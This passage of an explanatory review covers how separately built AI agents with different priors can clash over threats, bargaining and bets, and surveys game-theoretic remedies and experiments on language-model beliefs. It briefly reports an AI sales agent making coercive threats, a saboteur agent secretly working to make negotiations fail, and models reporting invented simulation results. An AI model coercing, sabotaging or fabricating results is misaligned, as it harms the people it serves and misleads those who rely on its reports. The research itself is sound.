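
In general, the threshold is the cost of giving in divided by the cost of the executed threat.

Suppose p is 0.1. Refusing then costs B's company only $1 million on average, so B will refuse. But the sales agent, which can commit, believes that B's probability is 0.4. At 0.4, refusing would cost B's company $4 million on average, so the sales agent expects B to pay. It commits and makes the threat, B refuses, and deliveries stop. Together the two companies lose $15 million, although each agent acted sensibly given what it believed.

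The sales agent's mistake does harm only because the threshold of 0.2 lies between B's actual probability, 0.1, and the sales agent's estimate of it, 0.4. The sales agent would have made no threat if it had thought B's probability was 0.15, and B would have paid if its probability had really been 0.25. The threat can seem worthwhile even if the sales agent isn't certain of B's belief. It gains $2 million if B pays and loses $5 million if B refuses, so it only needs to be more than 5/7 (about 71%) sure that B will pay.

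The example assumes that hearing the threat doesn't change B's probability that the sales agent is committed, which is right if bluffers are as likely to make such threats as committed agents. If B thought that committed agents always made them and bluffers made them a quarter of the time, the threat would raise that probability from 0.10 to 0.31, and B would pay. So the sales agent also needs to know how B interprets threats.

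### The prior selection problem

In *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, Clifton (2020) uses a threat of this kind to show what can go wrong when several principals separately build and deploy AI agents. The standard solution concept for games with private information is Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each player does what is best for it given its own information and a common prior over everyone's information. But separate development doesn't ensure that the agents have a common prior, or even common knowledge of each other's priors. Clifton calls the task of getting them to use compatible priors the prior selection problem.

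Clifton suggests that selecting a prior can make sense, even though an agent's probabilities are supposed to be what it believes, because there may be many reasonable priors. This applies especially to an agent whose "beliefs" are some complicated property of a neural network.

If B and the sales agent use the same probability and this is common knowledge, nobody carries out a threat. At 0.1, the sales agent knows that B would refuse, so it makes no threat. At 0.4, it makes the threat and B pays. It is also enough for the sales agent to know B's probability, even if its own is different. But B can't credibly announce its probability, because it would want to claim a number below 0.2 whatever it believed.

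B's company also does much better with a shared probability of 0.1 than with 0.4. Two developers may therefore agree that their agents need a common prior but disagree about which one to use.

Agents that share a common prior can still face what Clifton calls the equilibrium selection problem. In one example, two players repeatedly play a version of Chicken, a game in which each wants the other to give way and a collision is bad for both. If they take turns giving way, the first player averages 1.75 and the second 0.5. If the first player gives way twelve times for every seven times the second does, each averages about 0.9. Either arrangement could seem fair, and two agents trained separately to enforce different arrangements might keep colliding.

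### Why watching the other agent may not be enough

B could try to learn about the sales agent from its past behaviour. Clifton argues in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* that this can fail no matter how much data B has, because several models of another agent may make the same predictions about everything B can observe.

Clifton's example is the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money, say $100. They divide the money as proposed if the responder accepts, and neither gets anything if it refuses. Suppose the responder always refuses less than $20. It may dislike unfair offers, or it may want a reputation for refusing them so that people offer it more later. In Clifton's model, it accepts an unfair offer only if the money is worth more than its dislike of unfairness plus the future benefit of refusing. Under the fairness explanation,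 the dislike is worth $15 and the future benefit $5, and under the reputation explanation these amounts are swapped. Both add up to $20, so the proposer can't tell which explanation is right, however many games it watches.

Now the proposer meets this responder in a game that both know to be the last, so the future benefit disappears. The responder will accept anything above $15 if the fairness explanation is right, and anything above $5 if the reputation explanation is right. An offer just above $15 is sure to succeed and leaves the proposer about $85, while an offer just above $5 leaves about $95 but succeeds only if the reputation explanation is right. The proposer should therefore make the low offer if it gives that explanation a probability above 85/95, or about 89%. If the fairness explanation is right, a proposer that started at 90% gets nothing, while one that started at 50% offers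 just above $15 and makes a deal.

A sales agent that has carried out all its past threats may have done so to protect its reputation, so its record is weak evidence of what it would do with no reputation to protect. Data from one-off threats would help, but these may be rare, particularly when the stakes are high. Clifton adds that the number of possible explanations grows when agents also model each other's models, and that agents sometimes deliberately make their private information impossible to infer.

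Clifton suggests choosing the agents' initial priors carefully and making sure that the agents consider all the explanations that fit the data. The second suggestion would help a proposer that had ignored the fairness explanation, but not one that had considered it and given it a probability of only 10%.

### Fixing a common probability

The most complete remedy Clifton lists is for the principals to build a single agent together, but they would then have to solve the problems of merging. They could instead build separate agents but agree on the learning algorithms, including how each agent turns public evidence into probabilities. If B and the sales agent calculated p by the same method from the same data, B would give in exactly when the sales agent expected it to. Clifton thinks this much coordination may be unrealistic and that developers might agree only on procedures for the most dangerous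 encounters.

One such procedure averages the agents' reported probabilities, but this rewards misreporting. If B reports 0.1 and the sales agent reports 0.4, the average is 0.25 and B has to pay. B would do better to report 0, which lowers the average to 0.2, and the sales agent would then do better to report more than 0.4. If B reports 0 and the sales agent reports 1, the average is 0.5 whatever they believe.

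Clifton's alternative is for the agents to agree in advance on a loss function, which measures how badly a probability fits the data both have seen. They then use the probability with the smallest loss. For example, suppose they have records of 40 similar threats, and the threatener was committed in 6 of them. If the loss is the average squared error, the best-fitting probability is 6/40 = 0.15, so the sales agent makes no threat. The agents don't have to report their beliefs, so they can't gain by lying about them.

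The agents still have to agree on which records count. If 3 of the 10 most recent threateners were committed, using only those records gives an estimate of 0.30, and B has to pay. Developers would probably find it easier to choose the records and the loss function before they knew whose agent would be making threats. Weak identifiability is also a problem for the procedure. Two explanations that fit the data equally well have the same loss, so a rule for choosing between them acts as a prior.

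B must also act on the agreed probability. If the formula gives 0.30 and B privately believes 0.1, B expects to save money by refusing, so its developer has to build it to pay anyway. Clifton does not say how agents should decide when to use such a procedure, but suggests the decision may depend on what they believe about each other's beliefs. A threatener that thought a mismatch likely enough might prefer to settle on a common probability first.

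In *Collaborative game specification*, Clifton (2021) looks for a way to average agents' reports without encouraging large lies. In a computational example, two agents play Chicken with slightly different estimates of the payoffs. If each acts on its own estimate, both refuse to give way a quarter of the time. Instead, they can report their estimates and, if the reports are close enough, average them and play the equilibrium with the highest total payoff in the averaged game. An agent that exaggerates too much therefore risks losing the deal. Honest agents with very different estimates also lose it, so the method is least reliable when the agents disagree most. Clifton acknowledges that developers who train agents to use this method still have to solve the prior selection problem.

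### Is the prior the real problem?

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah summarised Clifton's 2020 post in the Alignment Newsletter but preferred to describe the problem differently. Shah wrote that what an agent should do depends on who its partner is, and that an agent that is wrong about its partner can do arbitrarily badly. On this view, a difference in priors is just one way an agent can fail to know its partner.

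In the comments on the post, Clifton replied that the principals could in theory coordinate so that their agents know each other. Shah answered that they might then as well deploy a single agent. Shah also thought that outcomes should be fairly good if even one agent knows the other, and that nobody would carry out a threat if everything were deterministic. This fits the supplier example, where the sales agent would make no threat if it knew that B would refuse. Another commenter thought that principals might coordinate somewhat, but not enough to cover every situation their agents would meet.

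Shah also argued that two agents can't both have complete Bayesian beliefs about each other, because A's beliefs about B would have to include B's beliefs about A (the same circularity that makes a grain of truth hard to find). Michael Dennis replied that game theorists usually avoid this by giving all the agents beliefs about one set of possible worlds, each of which includes the agents' own states of mind. Clifton agreed, but said that someone must then choose the common prior over those worlds, which is the prior selection problem again. Dennis replied that agents need to agree only on which worlds are possible, not on how likely they are. This seems right, but the agents' beliefs about each other could still be inaccurate even though they are well defined.

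Shah's remaining objection was that the formal approach would encourage solutions that work only for ideal agents. Clifton had some sympathy with this but expected the mathematics to help in finding practical methods. Both thought the formal approach was useful for showing that the problem doesn't disappear when stated precisely.

Shah's description covers more cases, including agents that aren't Bayesian, but Clifton's identifies something specific that two developers could agree on without revealing everything about their agents.

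### Rules that work whatever the agents believe

Instead of giving agents the same beliefs, one can try to design rules under which their beliefs about each other don't matter. The economist Robert Wilson wrote in 1987 that game theory is good at analysing trading rules that everyone really does know. He thought it went wrong in assuming that everyone also knows the probabilities each agent assigns to the others' possible preferences or information. Economists now use the name "Wilson doctrine" for the principle that a mechanism, such as the rules of an auction, shouldn't depend on details like these.

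For example, suppose A and B both want the supplier's last batch of parts, and the higher bidder gets it at the price the lower bidder offered. If the batch is worth $100 to A, A should bid $100 whatever it thinks B will do. Bidding less can only make A miss a chance to buy the batch for less than $100, and bidding more can only make A pay more than $100.

Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris take a more general approach, called robust mechanism design. Like Harsanyi, they define an agent's type to include its beliefs about the other agents, which lets them drop assumptions about those beliefs one at a time. In related work, Gabriel Carroll judges mechanisms by their worst-case performance.

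Mechanisms that ignore beliefs can prevent deals that would benefit both sides. If a buyer and a seller can trade only at a fixed price of $50, neither has a reason to lie about what a part is worth to it. But the seller will refuse to sell a part that costs it $55, even if the part is worth $70 to the buyer and both could gain from a price in between.

The agents must also accept a mechanism's rules, or someone must impose them. A sales agent that threatens to stop deliveries no longer follows the ordinary rules of trade, so a mechanism can help B only if a court or trading platform can enforce it.

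### Revealing secrets on conditions

Private information can cause conflict even when an agent could prove what it knows, because proving it may be dangerous. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) shows this by adapting Slantchev and Tarar's model of war. In the earlier example, a strong opponent could have avoided war by letting inspectors confirm its strength, since the other country would then have demanded 40 of the 100 at stake instead of 90.

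But suppose the inspectors would also discover a weak point in the opponent's defences, and the opponent would lose 30 in an attack on it. If the opponent allowed the inspection, it would keep 60 of the territory but end up with only 30 after the attack. It expects 60 from a war without an inspection, so it keeps the inspectors out and fights.

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each side submits a program that can read the other's program before deciding what to reveal. The opponent's program could admit the inspectors only if the first country's program will not exploit the weak point, and will demand 90 from a weak opponent but 30 from a strong one. The first country then gets 60 on average instead of 55. A strong opponent keeps 70 instead of the 60 it expected from war, and a weak one keeps 10, as before. If either side submits a different program, the other side punishes it and reveals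 nothing.

Such programs can provably support any feasible outcome in which every player expects at least as much as it could get if the others punished it. This includes every outcome that is Pareto-optimal once all the facts are known.

The simplest programs cooperate only with exact copies of a particular program. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes this approach as brittle. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also construct programs that simulate each other. To prevent an endless loop of simulations, each program has a small chance of cooperating without simulating the other. Another program can exploit this, but if the chance is 1%, it gains at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

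All this requires agents that can read each other's code, prove that they are running it, and keep the secrets in it hidden until the conditions are met. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time could do this. Their theorem also assumes a common prior over the private facts, because each player uses that prior to compare the deal with being punished.

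Disclosure wouldn't necessarily protect B from the sales agent. If the sales agent could prove it was committed, B would pay, and deliveries would continue. But being able to prove it would also give the sales agent a reason to commit itself.

### Making conflict cheaper

Agents that can't agree about how a conflict would go may still be able to agree to make it less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change that leaves every party at least as well off as it would have been without the change, however the parties would have behaved. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea for people who let delegates play a game for them.

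*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties that would go to war over a territory. They could instead tell their delegates to hold a lottery in which each side's chance equals its chance of winning the war. In the earlier example, each side was 70% sure of winning territory worth 100 and valued the war at 60, so each would value this lottery at 70. But someone has to set the odds, and the two sides disagree about how likely each is to win the war. A lottery with even odds would be worth only 50 to each, so both would rather fight.

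*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) avoids having to set odds by letting the players make the same choices with lower stakes. In its version of Chicken, each player can dare or swerve. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and itself 0. Conceding is always worse for the second player than swerving, so it would normally never concede.

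Before playing, they sign a binding agreement. Each secretly writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and what they write determines what happens. If at least one has written "swerve", the second player concedes, and they share the 8 as the agreement specifies. If both have written "dare", they really do collide, but only with a probability of 5/12, and otherwise both swerve. The payoffs are:

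| | Both dare | One dares, the other swerves | Both swerve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | −9 each | 5 for daring, 1 for swerving | 3 each |
| With the agreement | −2 each | 5 for daring, 3 for swerving | 4 each |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the incentives stay the same. In both games, a player should dare if it thinks the other has less than a 1 in 6 chance of daring. If each is 90% sure that the other will swerve, both dare, but in the new game they lose 2 each instead of 9. They don't need to agree about what would have happened. Nobody has to report a belief either, which matters because in Chicken each player might claim to expect its favourite outcome whatever it really believed.

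The players must know the payoffs, be able to make binding commitments, and play the new game just as they would have played the old one. An earlier paper, *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025), uses commitments that can be verified afterwards. Clifton noted in 2021 that safe Pareto improvements seem to require a common, explicit model of the game, so agents that disagree about how bad a collision would be may be unable to use them.

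This kind of rescaling doesn't work for the threat to stop deliveries. If B pays, $2 million moves from one company to the other, so no agreement between the two companies can improve on that outcome for both. The same is true of the outcome in which the sales agent makes no threat. Both outcomes therefore have to keep their payoffs, and a rescaling that leaves two different payoffs unchanged for each company can't change what it gets if deliveries stop. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that contracts with an outside party make safe improvements possible in almost any game where the players' total payoff can vary, but an outside party has to be willing to enter into such a contract.

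DiGiovanni and colleagues change only the outcomes that are bad for everyone. In their example, two AI assistants choose a meeting time for their principals. A meeting in slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth the reverse, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. This can happen if each assistant expects the other to give way.

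The assistants could be programs that first work out what they would do by default. If their defaults lead to different slots, each announces a set of outcomes it would accept instead, which can depend on the other's program, and they choose an outcome that is in both sets. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each player expects to do at least as well if it is willing to accept its worst payoff among all the Pareto-optimal outcomes. This holds even if the players' beliefs about each other are different and wrong. In this example, that worst payoff is 1, so slot 3 is always available as a fallback.

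This guarantee is worthless when two parties divide a cake, because giving the whole cake to either one is Pareto-optimal. The players must also use the same rule for picking an outcome from the overlap, though they have no reason to fight over which rule.

The most important assumption is that nobody treats a player worse for being willing to renegotiate, which is doubtful for threats. If a refused threat led to a mild compromise instead of a $5 million loss for the supplier, the sales agent would risk less by making threats, and B might face more of them.

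A third party can also use safe improvements. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers someone who must choose which of two games Alice and Bob will play, without knowing which equilibrium they would reach in either. A company running a marketplace for AI agents could compare two sets of trading rules this way, but it would need assumptions about how the agents' behaviour under one set relates to their behaviour under the other.

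## What experiments show about the beliefs of language-model agents

In the examples, A and B have a definite probability for every event because the theory requires one, but a language model may not. Its estimate of a supplier's reliability may depend on the wording of the question or on the rest of the chat.

*BASIL* (2025), a paper on models that give in too easily to users' opinions, defines a model's belief as the probability the model gives when asked for one. This definition leaves open whether anything inside the model corresponds to that number.

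### Does a language model have a prior?

If a model has a prior, its probabilities should at least be consistent with one another. Suppose that in one chat it gives a supplier a 60% chance of being reliable, and in another it gives the same supplier a 50% chance of being unreliable. Someone could sell it a ticket for $0.60 that pays $1 if the supplier is reliable, and a ticket for $0.50 that pays $1 if the supplier is unreliable. The seller would collect $1.10 and pay out $1 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

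Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in three models' forecasts of political, economic and other events. They tested three rules, with ten sets of questions for each: the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 1, a broad event must be at least as likely as a narrower one it includes, and two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. For almost every combination of model and rule, the model broke the rule in more than half the sets when it answered the questions in separate chats. When it answered them all in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on three of the 30 sets and Gemma 4 31B on one.

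The better models can keep their probabilities consistent when they can see their earlier answers, but not across separate chats. A company running two copies of the same model as purchasing agents could therefore lose money to a middleman. Filbry and colleagues recommend keeping an explicit record of a model's beliefs, which would let separate chats start from the same probabilities.

They also tested how the models update their beliefs, using invented worlds that the models couldn't have read about. Each world has eight classes of protein with made-up names, and six experiments that help tell them apart. The prompt states a prior over the classes and exact rules for how likely each result is, so there is only one correct posterior. Without a reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, all five models ended up giving the true class a probability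 at least 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian did. The three models that had such a mode were nearly exact when they used it.

A harder version had no simple formula for the posterior. The models identified the need for a simulation but could not run one, and they sometimes reported invented results. Once Gemini 2.5 Pro could run its own Python code, it came close to the correct answer.

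Models can therefore apply Bayes' rule quite accurately to numbers they are given. They do less well with the probabilities they learn in training. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) studied models trained only to predict text, and treated a model's probability for a phrase as its belief. For example, they measured how likely a model was to continue "My favourite author is" with "William Shakespeare" or "Jane Austen", and how likely the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" was after each name. By Bayes' rule, these numbers determine how far the odds between the two names should move if the sentence comes first.

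The correlation between predicted and actual changes was higher in larger models, at 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model and 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters. But the actual changes were too small in every model. When the Qwen model's own probabilities implied that its odds should rise fourfold, the odds typically only about doubled. Imran and colleagues caution that the probability of a phrase may not be the belief a model would act on. They also tested only small models.

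*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports that models also failed an earlier test, in 2024, of whether they update like a Bayesian. Suppose a model gives the next coin toss a 60% chance of landing heads, then reads a series of further tosses that it generated itself. If it is Bayesian, its forecast should stay at 60% on average, because the tosses come from its own forecasts and the upward and downward changes should cancel out.

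An agent may act on probabilities that differ from those it states, so *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) measures stated and internal beliefs separately while models play games. For most practical purposes, though, a language-model agent's prior is the set of probabilities it settles on within one chat, which may change in the next.

### Stated priors and trained priors

In the protein experiment, the prompt contained a prior, while Imran and colleagues looked for one the model had learned in training. Researchers call both priors, so the two are easy to confuse.

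A prior stated in a prompt is evidence that the model must weigh against what it learned in training. This is easy when the prior concerns an invented protein, because training included nothing about it. But if the prompt gives a real supplier a 70% chance of being reliable, the training data may include a hundred news articles suggesting that the supplier is unreliable.

The agent's principal can read a prior stated in the prompt, change it, and show it to the other side. The principal has to estimate a trained prior by asking the model many questions, and the answers may vary between chats. Two companies could put the same prior in both agents' prompts, but the agents would have a common prior only if both fully adopted it. Most of the theorems also require each agent to know that the other has adopted it.

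Experiments with stated priors test how well models follow instructions about probability, but not how much the beliefs of two developers' models would differ without those instructions.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Models from different developers often make the same mistakes, which suggests that their beliefs are more alike than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both had answered wrongly. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although neither company had announced any connection between the models. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors.

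*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern on multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 hard science questions, and all four were wrong on 6 of them. That is too few questions to show much, but the models were often confident in the wrong answers they shared.

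None of this shows that the models have a common prior. Suppose one model thinks a supplier is 90% likely to be reliable and another thinks 60%. On a test that offers only "reliable" and "unreliable", both choose "reliable", and both are wrong if the supplier is unreliable. But the first model could still pay the second 75 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the supplier is reliable, and each would expect to gain 15 cents. A multiple-choice test records only the answer a model thinks most likely. To have a common prior, the models must assign the same probability to every event, including what the other agent might have seen.

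Two agents with a common prior can make different mistakes if they have been given different reports. Correlated errors are evidence that models have learned similar things from similar text, and perhaps that their priors are closer than they would be by chance. These errors also mean that a company can't put much weight on its model agreeing with another developer's.

### What a stated prior does to a negotiation

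*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) is the most direct test of how a prior affects bargaining between language models. In it, a buyer and a seller negotiate the number of units and the total price. Only the buyer knows whether demand for the product is high or low. Demand matters a lot to the seller because, by the study's formulas, the best contract is worth about $2,160 to the two sides together when demand is high and $960 when it is low.

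They alternate offers for up to ten rounds. In this part of the study, each extra round multiplies the buyer's payoff by 0.4 and the seller's by 0.9, so the buyer has more reason to hurry. Liang and Xu tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, with each model playing both sides. They set the seller's prior probability of high demand at 30%, 50% or 70%, and ran 540 negotiations at each level:

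| | Prior of 30% | Prior of 50% | Prior of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 98.1% | 99.3% | 97.8% |
| Share of the possible joint profit achieved | 92.7% | 95.0% | 93.6% |
| Buyer's share of the profit, all models | 44.2% | 40.2% | 37.1% |
| Buyer's share, Google's Gemini models | 31.1% | 28.5% | 19.2% |
| Buyer's share, OpenAI's models | 28.1% | 23.4% | 20.1% |
| Buyer's share, Alibaba's Qwen models | 72.8% | 68.3% | 71.0% |

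The prior affected how the two sides divided their profit but hardly affected how much they made together. As expected, Gemini and OpenAI sellers took a larger share when their prompt described high demand as likely. Qwen sellers took about 30% regardless of the prior in their prompt.

Half the buyers had high demand whatever prior the sellers were given, so sellers with a prior of 70% were too optimistic. In the bargaining models discussed earlier, such optimism can prevent or delay a deal. Here almost every pair still reached a deal, but it took 2.86 rounds on average, slightly more than the 2.61 rounds when the prior was 30%.

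The differences between developers' models were larger than the effect of the prior. Raising the prior from 30% to 70% lowered Gemini buyers' share by 12 percentage points, while Qwen buyers' share was 40 to 52 points higher than Gemini buyers', depending on the prior. In separate matches between different developers' best models, swapping the buyer and seller roles changed the division by 7 to 18 points.

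The study doesn't show whether different trained priors explain this behaviour. Qwen sellers may expect buyers to walk away from a tough offer, but they may instead put more weight on reaching an agreement, or be poor at bargaining when they sell. Several explanations also fit the responder who refuses low offers in Clifton's ultimatum game.

A stated prior can also concern the other agents. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five agents negotiate over projects such as a permit scheme for city freight depots. A deal needed four of the five to accept, and one agent's secret goal was for every negotiation to fail. The same agents met 20 times. After each meeting, every agent updated a trust score between 0 and 1 for each of the others, and only these scores carried over to the next meeting.

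The scores normally started at 0.5. In a test with one model, Grok 4.1 Fast, Sarker and colleagues also started them at 0.1 and 0.9. Agents were 14 percentage points more likely to give the saboteur their lowest score when scores started at 0.1 than when they started at 0.9. But they reached agreement in 51.5% of negotiations with the 0.1 start and 53.5% with the other two, a difference well within the margin of error. One reason may be that every counterpart started with the same score, so the starting scores didn't help agents identify the saboteur.

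Better information about the saboteur did help, but only when the agents were told how to use it. In another group of negotiations, agents that received informative scores without advice on using them reached agreement 35.5% of the time. When Sarker and colleagues added advice to the same scores, agreement rose to 66%. With the same advice but every score fixed at 0.5, it was 49%. In the theory, a rational agent automatically acts on its beliefs, but these agents often didn't.

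### When the agents know everything

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested whether disclosing private information, such as the supply-chain buyers had, makes agreement easier. They used ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. In one setting, a buyer and a seller bargain over the price of a single item. Both know that the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anything from 20 to 100. Depending on the condition, they learn nothing more about each other, learn only whether some price would benefit both, or learn the exact cost and value.

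Erdogan and colleagues used Nash's product of the two sides' gains to score each outcome from 0 for no deal to 1 for an even split. A deal that gives one side 90% of the gain scores 0.36. With six messages allowed, moving from the second level of information to the third raised GPT-6 Sol's average score from 0.71 to 0.83, but lowered Grok 4.7's from 0.71 to 0.17. Grok agents reached a deal every time, up from 80% of the time, but their deals became very unequal, and sellers that made the first offer took 98.7% of the gain.

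In another setting, three buyers and three sellers each submit one price simultaneously, and a buyer and a seller trade only if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. When Claude Opus 5.5 agents knew only how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked, they achieved 94.6% of the possible gains. When they knew every exact value and cost, they achieved only 64.1%, because sellers asked for more, buyers offered less, and many worthwhile trades didn't happen. Agents also did worse on average with full information in all six pairings of models from different developers.

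The Opus agents were copies of one model, and all values and costs were disclosed. They still had to guess what prices the others would submit, and the prompt gave no probabilities for those prices. Some may have expected the other side to give way, as the optimists did when they divided the pie. Others may have accepted the risk of losing a trade for the chance of a better price. Either way, the agents didn't anticipate each other well, even with identical training and full disclosure.

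### Agents that trade and bet

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared language models with a program that has an explicit prior. In the game, three players trade coloured chips. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player has a private value for every other colour, drawn uniformly at random from $0.10 to $1.00, a range they all know.

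The Bayesian program starts from the known range of values and rules out those that don't fit the other players' choices. For example, if a player refuses to trade a blue chip for a green one, the program rules out values below $0.50 for that player's blue chips. Other players often rejected its aggressive proposals, but groups of three such programs still achieved 74% to 80% of the possible gains. In the three-colour version, groups of people achieved 59% and groups of language models up to 62%. The language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro (both from 2024), made cautious offers that other models usually accepted.

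Qian and colleagues never mixed player types, so every Bayesian program faced others with the same correct prior. The experiment shows that an explicit prior can be useful under those conditions, but it does not show how the program would do against an opponent with a different prior.

Erdogan and colleagues report that in December 2025, Claude agents made 186 deals worth more than $4,000 on behalf of about seventy Anthropic employees. Such trades can benefit both sides without any difference in beliefs, because people value goods differently. Prediction markets, where a share pays out only if some event happens, are a better place to look for bets.

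In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten language-model agents each start with $100 and trade on 50 questions. An agent bets if its stated confidence in an answer is higher than the price, and it stakes a fraction of its wealth equal to the difference. With a confidence of 0.80 and a price of 0.55, it stakes a quarter of its wealth. Because the agents keep their winnings, those that predict well gain influence over later prices, much as the better forecaster gains priority in Critch's recursion.

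This is closer than the negotiation experiments to a market in which agents trade on their trained beliefs, because the bets depend on the agents' own confidence. But the agents tended to be right or wrong together. If ten forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging their forecasts reduces error only about as much as averaging 1.8 independent ones. The paper attributes the agents' similarity to preference optimisation, a stage of training that teaches models to give answers people prefer.

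Trading in this market isn't evidence that the agents have different priors. They trade with an automated market maker that can lose up to about $69 on each question, so even agents with a common prior could all expect to profit. The theorem that rules out betting under a common prior applies to agents who can win only from each other.

*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) describes a market in which ten GPT-5.2 agents see different private evidence and trade with one another. In pilot runs, agents instructed to avoid risk rarely traded and put most of their money elsewhere. The researchers wanted active traders, so they left such agents out of the main experiment. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it makes the market a poor test of whether agents with the same prior refuse to bet.

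*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) uses three traders with different private information. In every round, a new copy of the model plays each trader and receives that trader's private information and earlier reasoning as text. Only this text carries what the trader has learned from one round to the next. Since forecasts can vary a lot between chats, the text may affect a trader's forecasts as much as the model does.

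### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments gives two language-model agents openly different priors and lets them write contingent contracts. Liang and Xu's supply-chain study varied a shared prior, and the buyer's demand was the only private information. Their contracts also set payments that didn't depend on how demand turned out. Erdogan and colleagues gave both bargainers the same prior and let them agree only on a price. Some of the options in Sarker and colleagues' negotiations had names like "Performance benchmarks with defined trigger points", but each option was worth a fixed number of points to each agent, whatever happened later.

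The prediction markets let agents trade claims on uncertain events, but the researchers didn't assign the agents openly different priors. In the frozen-lake experiment, the machine served two principals with openly different beliefs, but those beliefs were mathematical models supplied in advance, and the principals never negotiated.

A direct test could use the original purchasing agents. One agent's prompt would put the chance that the supplier is reliable at 80%, and the other's would put it at 31%. Both agents would know both numbers and could sign any contract they liked. In a second version, the agents would start from the same prior but read different reports. The theory predicts that they will bet in the first version but, after openly comparing their probabilities, refuse to bet in the second.

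The first version would be hard to get working. An agent that reads "your counterpart puts the probability at 31%" may treat the number as evidence and lower its own estimate, which would be sensible if it suspects that the counterpart has information it lacks. The researchers would have to explain that neither estimate is based on evidence, but an agent that believed this might also doubt its own estimate.
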